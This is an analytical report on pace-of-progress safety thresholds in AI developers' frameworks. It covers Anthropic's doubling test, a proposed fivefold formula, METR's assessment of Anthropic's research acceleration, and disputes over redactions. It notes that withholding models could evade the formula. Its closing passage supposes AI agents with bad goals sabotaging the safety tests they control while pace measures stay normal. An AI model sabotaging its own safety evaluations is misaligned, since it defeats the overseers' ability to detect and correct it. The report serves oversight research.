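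OpenAI's safety framework has no intern level, so reaching the intern milestone does not in itself trigger safeguards. The framework's High level, its mid-career threshold, depends on how much researchers gain. Many weak assistants can add as much as one strong one, so an assistant less skilled than a mid-career engineer could take OpenAI past that threshold. If a mid-career assistant would add half a researcher's output, 3.1 agent-workdays would match it at about a sixth of a human workday each, but not at a tenth. This comparison is loose because OpenAI counted people in research support roles among its researchers.

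### One developer's models against every level

Anthropic published the most verdicts in 2026, and the table compares its models with every level Anthropic or OpenAI uses. The dates are those of the system cards. "No verdict" means Anthropic did not judge the model against that level, either because its policy at the time did not include the level or because only OpenAI uses it.

| Level | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Opus 5.5 (September) | Mythos 5.2 (November) |
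|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern, as OpenAI defines it | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Entry-level researcher | Not reached, but harder to rule out | No verdict; 1 of 18 staff thought it could already replace one | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Mid-career assistant for every researcher | No verdict | No verdict; staff in a separate poll estimated about four times the output | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
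| Whole research staff | No verdict | Not close | Well below | Far from it | Not close |

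## Using the pace of AI progress in place of a person

To apply a pace threshold, an assessor divides the recent rate of model improvement by the rate in a baseline period and checks whether the result exceeds a set number. Anthropic declared its pace threshold met in November 2026, one day after judging that its newest model was not close to replacing its research staff.

### What Anthropic means by double

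Anthropic requires progress at double the baseline rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Anthropic's policy. In a normal year, a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate, two years of progress happen in one, so effective compute grows about 81-fold (9 × 9).

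If the normal pace is 9-fold growth a year, doubling it means 81-fold growth in a year, because growth compounds. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling researchers' output would probably not achieve that.

Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity. Anthropic can cross the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. Including expected doublings allows an early warning, and it is how Anthropic could declare the threshold met in November because of models it had not yet released. But outsiders can't check an expected doubling against test scores, as they can an observed one.

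### The July 2026 amendment

Suppose Anthropic's fastest sustained progress, before AI gave much help, was 16 points a year on some index of ability. The company now manages 16 points a year with AI, but would manage only 8 without it because good ideas have become harder to find.

Under the April 2026 wording, this company has doubled its pace, because 16 points a year is twice what it would have achieved without AI. Under the July amendment, it must also double its fastest sustained pace from before AI gave much help, which means reaching 32 points a year. Using AI only to keep the pace steady therefore doesn't count.

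There is a good case for this change if the danger is the speed of AI progress. Progress is 16 points a year in both periods, so regulators and security teams have as much time to react as before. The past rate is also easier to establish, because it is on record and the rate without AI has to be guessed. Measuring the past rate over at least three model generations keeps one lucky release from setting the standard.

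The case is weaker if the danger is that people lose track of the research. In the example, half of the company's progress now depends on AI, and its staff may understand much less of the research than they did when people alone achieved the same pace. The slowdown might also be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it and a new data centre opened, the company's pace could return to 16 without AI and reach 32 with it. The company would then cross the threshold with the same models it had the month before.

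Anthropic also has to decide which past generations had no significant AI help. Including a more recent, faster period raises the bar.

### A formula that outsiders could apply

Anterola and colleagues wanted a threshold that third parties could verify and that treated all developers alike. They looked for a minimum that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted in their pace thresholds. Google's wording, progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, fits almost any number, so they had to reconcile Anthropic's doubling with OpenAI's fivefold pace "for several months".

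They compared the thresholds by calculating how far ahead of its old trend each one puts a developer. At double the old pace for a year, a developer makes two years of progress, one more than normal. At five times the old pace for three months, it makes 15 months of progress, 12 more than normal. The two thresholds match if "several months" means three and if progress in 2024 ran at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, the period Anthropic used until April 2026.

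Anterola and colleagues then adopted the fivefold version. They regard it as a minimum that every company should accept, because a model has to be more capable to produce the same gain in a quarter of the time.

But the match holds only at those two points. A developer that progressed at four times its old pace for a year would be three years ahead of its trend without crossing the proposed threshold. One that progressed at five times its old pace for three months and then returned to normal would cross it when only one year ahead.

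To measure pace, the proposal uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the index combines many tests, it can keep rising as long as some of them remain hard. The obvious alternative, METR's time horizon, was already running short of hard tasks by May 2026. The calculation compares a company's best model with its previous best:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the two models' scores, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least 5 times a baseline rate, r₀, and the two releases are at least three months apart. A company that releases models more often compares its newer model with one released at least three months earlier.

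The baseline r₀ is the slope of the company's scores over a fixed past period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. Because the period is fixed, a steady acceleration can't raise the baseline it is measured against.

Because each company is measured against its own past, a slow one gets a lower bar. A developer that used to gain 16 points a year has to reach 80, while a rival that used to gain 8 has to reach only 40. The rival might manage that by copying existing techniques, with no help from AI. Anterola and colleagues mention an industry-wide baseline as an alternative, which would at least set the same bar for everyone.

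### Claude Mythos Preview under the formula

Anterola and colleagues tried the formula on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had released its previous best model, Opus 4.6, only 61 days earlier, so the team compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 instead. For the baseline, they used the gain between two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Comparison | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
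|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), the baseline | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 (145) to Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 (152) to Mythos Preview (161), ignoring the three-month rule | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Anthropic gained 16 points in each of the first two comparisons, so the ratio is 357 days divided by 134, or 2.66. The proposed threshold is 5, so Mythos Preview doesn't cross it. The model would have needed a score of about 175.

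The same ratio is well above 2. Anthropic's doubling test would still require the pace to hold for a year and automation to be a plausible cause, but on the numbers alone, whether the test is met depends on the choice of multiplier.

Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart in Anthropic's system card, so each may be slightly wrong. Such errors hardly matter here, because the ratio would still lie between about 2.1 and 3.4 if all four scores were off by one point in the worst directions. The baseline is a bigger weakness, because it rests on two models instead of a fitted trend and covers March 2024 to February 2025, which is neither of the periods they recommend.

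The scores also come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses a different selection of tests from Epoch's. Anthropic warns that they are not directly comparable to the public scores. The ratio is still meaningful, since every score in it comes from the same version. But an outsider couldn't reproduce it from Epoch's published figures or compare it with a ratio for OpenAI, and a common threshold was meant to allow such comparisons.

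### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest look at a developer's pace so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

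Its main conclusion is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings behind this. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was less certain overall and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

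Most people on the project had come to believe in the doubling, though they still disagreed among themselves. They had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power.

The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9 under alternative choices, and that it fell to 1.4 when the calculation included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for that drop: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anterola and colleagues are reassured by earlier work in which the index's slope didn't depend much on the tests chosen. But a pace threshold uses the ratio of two slopes, which is more sensitive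 to analytical choices, as the range of estimates here shows.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR got a higher one because it added the new models. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

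Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the gap this exposes in their formula. They would prefer to date each model from when the company could first use it internally, but companies often keep that date secret, so the formula uses release dates. A company could therefore avoid crossing the threshold by withholding a model from release, and only an audit would reveal this.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

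Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

That guess strongly affects what measured pace counts as a doubling. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.18 times the old pace without AI. Its actual pace is 1.6 times that, which is less than double. With the same 80% share, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI to have doubled it. A measured pace of 1.9 counts as a doubling only if progress without AI would have been slightly slower than the old pace.

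Both figures are too imprecise to rely on heavily. But the calculation shows that "twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different claims, and only the second matches the comparison in Anthropic's April wording.

The staff's own estimates are a poor check. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The poll figure is at least compatible with the rest of the evidence. If computing power and software each supply half of progress, a real 12-fold gain in research labour would multiply the overall pace by roughly 1.6 to 2.2, depending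 on how much software progress depends on labour.

The index can't show how AI is speeding up research. In interviews, staff said that AI was still doing so mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of part of the assessment, includes METR's reasons for thinking the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, because causes other than AI contributed more than the team allowed, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, or because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' effects in the real world. An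 unusually low starting rate is exactly what the July amendment was supposed to guard against, though it does so only if Anthropic has a faster period to use instead.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

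According to Mowshowitz, the full version ran to about 100 pages. The company also withheld a small amount of information from the team because it was too sensitive. He treats the index as only the part of the argument that METR could show, and suspects that the hidden part is stronger. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

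In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, added that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. He also said the assessment was separate from Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators in the company. The work with METR had begun earlier in the year.

### Whether Anthropic had already crossed

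Anthropic's published statements moved towards the threshold over about three months. In its risk report of August 2026, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

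A company reporting 1.97 against a limit of 2 could truthfully write "not yet", but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR thinks the July models may already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These judgements are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning.

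The estimates published in 2026 are all below 5, but they fall on both sides of 2:

| Estimate | Pace relative to baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.5, over 134 days | 2.66 | Anterola and colleagues |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | Brinsa |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
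| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Mowshowitz |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

The baselines differ, so the rows shouldn't be read as a trend. The first figure is probably the highest partly because it covers only 134 days, and one strong model raises the pace much more over that period than over a year.

Between the August report and the November declaration, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It added this disclosure to the filing for its share offering a few days before METR published its findings. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that the company first published the filing on October 26. The quoted wording comes from Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI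 but writes it in a personal capacity. The warning doesn't commit the company to a measurement. Share-offering documents list what might go wrong, and a company that leaves something out risks complaints from shareholders later.

Investors would also have read it alongside the company's ambitions. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the original filing, that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic is therefore trying to do something close to crossing the threshold. This gives it a reason to declare success, but also a reason to avoid the delay its policy can require.

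Before Anthropic's declaration of November 10, Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but did not present this as its position. The disagreement is partly about the word "likely". Since July, Anthropic's policy has required that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, while the older wording required only that it "could". METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, and saw a "significant risk" of faster acceleration. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident. A significant risk is enough for the older wording, but whether it amounts to "likely" is a matter of judgement.

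### The objection about computing power

Hyperdimensional names two sceptics among the early readers, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing for themselves. They complained that the assessment lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's growth in ability seemed to follow even faster growth in spending on computers.

The newsletter develops the second complaint. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI companies also use computers to run their models, and Anthropic's agents write code, design experiments and generate training data this way. Every leading developer has greatly expanded this kind of computing since the baseline period. On this view, the speed-up is real but comes from the company buying more computing power.

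This description is fair, but it doesn't refute the finding. Automating research means paying to run more agents. Anthropic's condition separates automation from "compute", and its wording doesn't make clear which of the two includes the cost of running ten times as many agents. The distinction affects how long the acceleration can last. If each further gain in speed requires an even larger increase in spending, the acceleration ends when the money runs out, but it could continue if better models get more research done for the same money.

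Anterola and colleagues argue that faster AI progress increases the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and lost jobs whatever its cause, so a threshold based on the rate of progress makes sense even when the cause is unknown. This is persuasive for governments trying to keep up, but a developer deciding whether its models are about to improve themselves out of its control mostly needs to know the cause.

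The OpenAI employee also asks who specified the "well-specified tasks" on which Anthropic's models are improving faster. He suspects that human researchers did, following human managers' priorities. He calls this weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to its own improvement, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, AI would plan and develop its successor by itself, and he sees almost no evidence of that. His employer has an interest in the question, but his view is supported by the interviews, in which staff described AI assisting people much more than replacing them.

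### Pace compared with a named person

A pace threshold avoids several questions that a reference researcher raises, such as what an entry-level researcher can do, whose new hires to use, and whether a vote of 1 in 18 is enough. It also covers a case that a replacement threshold misses, in which research accelerates sharply while people still do part of it. The comparison still involves human researchers, though, because the baseline is what they achieved in a past period with the computers and tools they had then. A developer therefore still has to choose a baseline year.

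The warning comes late, however, because a model can speed up research only after it exists, so its effect appears in the scores of its successors. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their formula looks backwards, and they accept this because a conservative threshold is easier for every company to adopt. Suppose a model finishes training in July and helps to build one that finishes in October. An assessor who scores the second model in November learns how useful the first one was, but the company is already using the second. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) asked the company for other evidence that would work as a leading indicator of AI progress. Adding "expect" to the threshold also brings the warning forward, but it means relying on the company's forecast.

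The pace of AI progress is also hard to measure from outside a developer. An assessor needs scores for unreleased models, a record of how computing power has grown and some idea of what people would have achieved without AI. METR had good access to all of this for eleven weeks and still ended with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which includes both a modest change and a clear crossing of the threshold.

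A pace threshold helps least with sabotage. A company might give its agents control of the code for its safety tests in the same year that its supply of new chips runs out. If the agents' help roughly cancels out the shortage, the company's models will improve at their usual speed. An assessor who computes the ratio of current to usual pace would then get about 1, even though an agent with bad goals would have all the access it needs to sabotage the tests.
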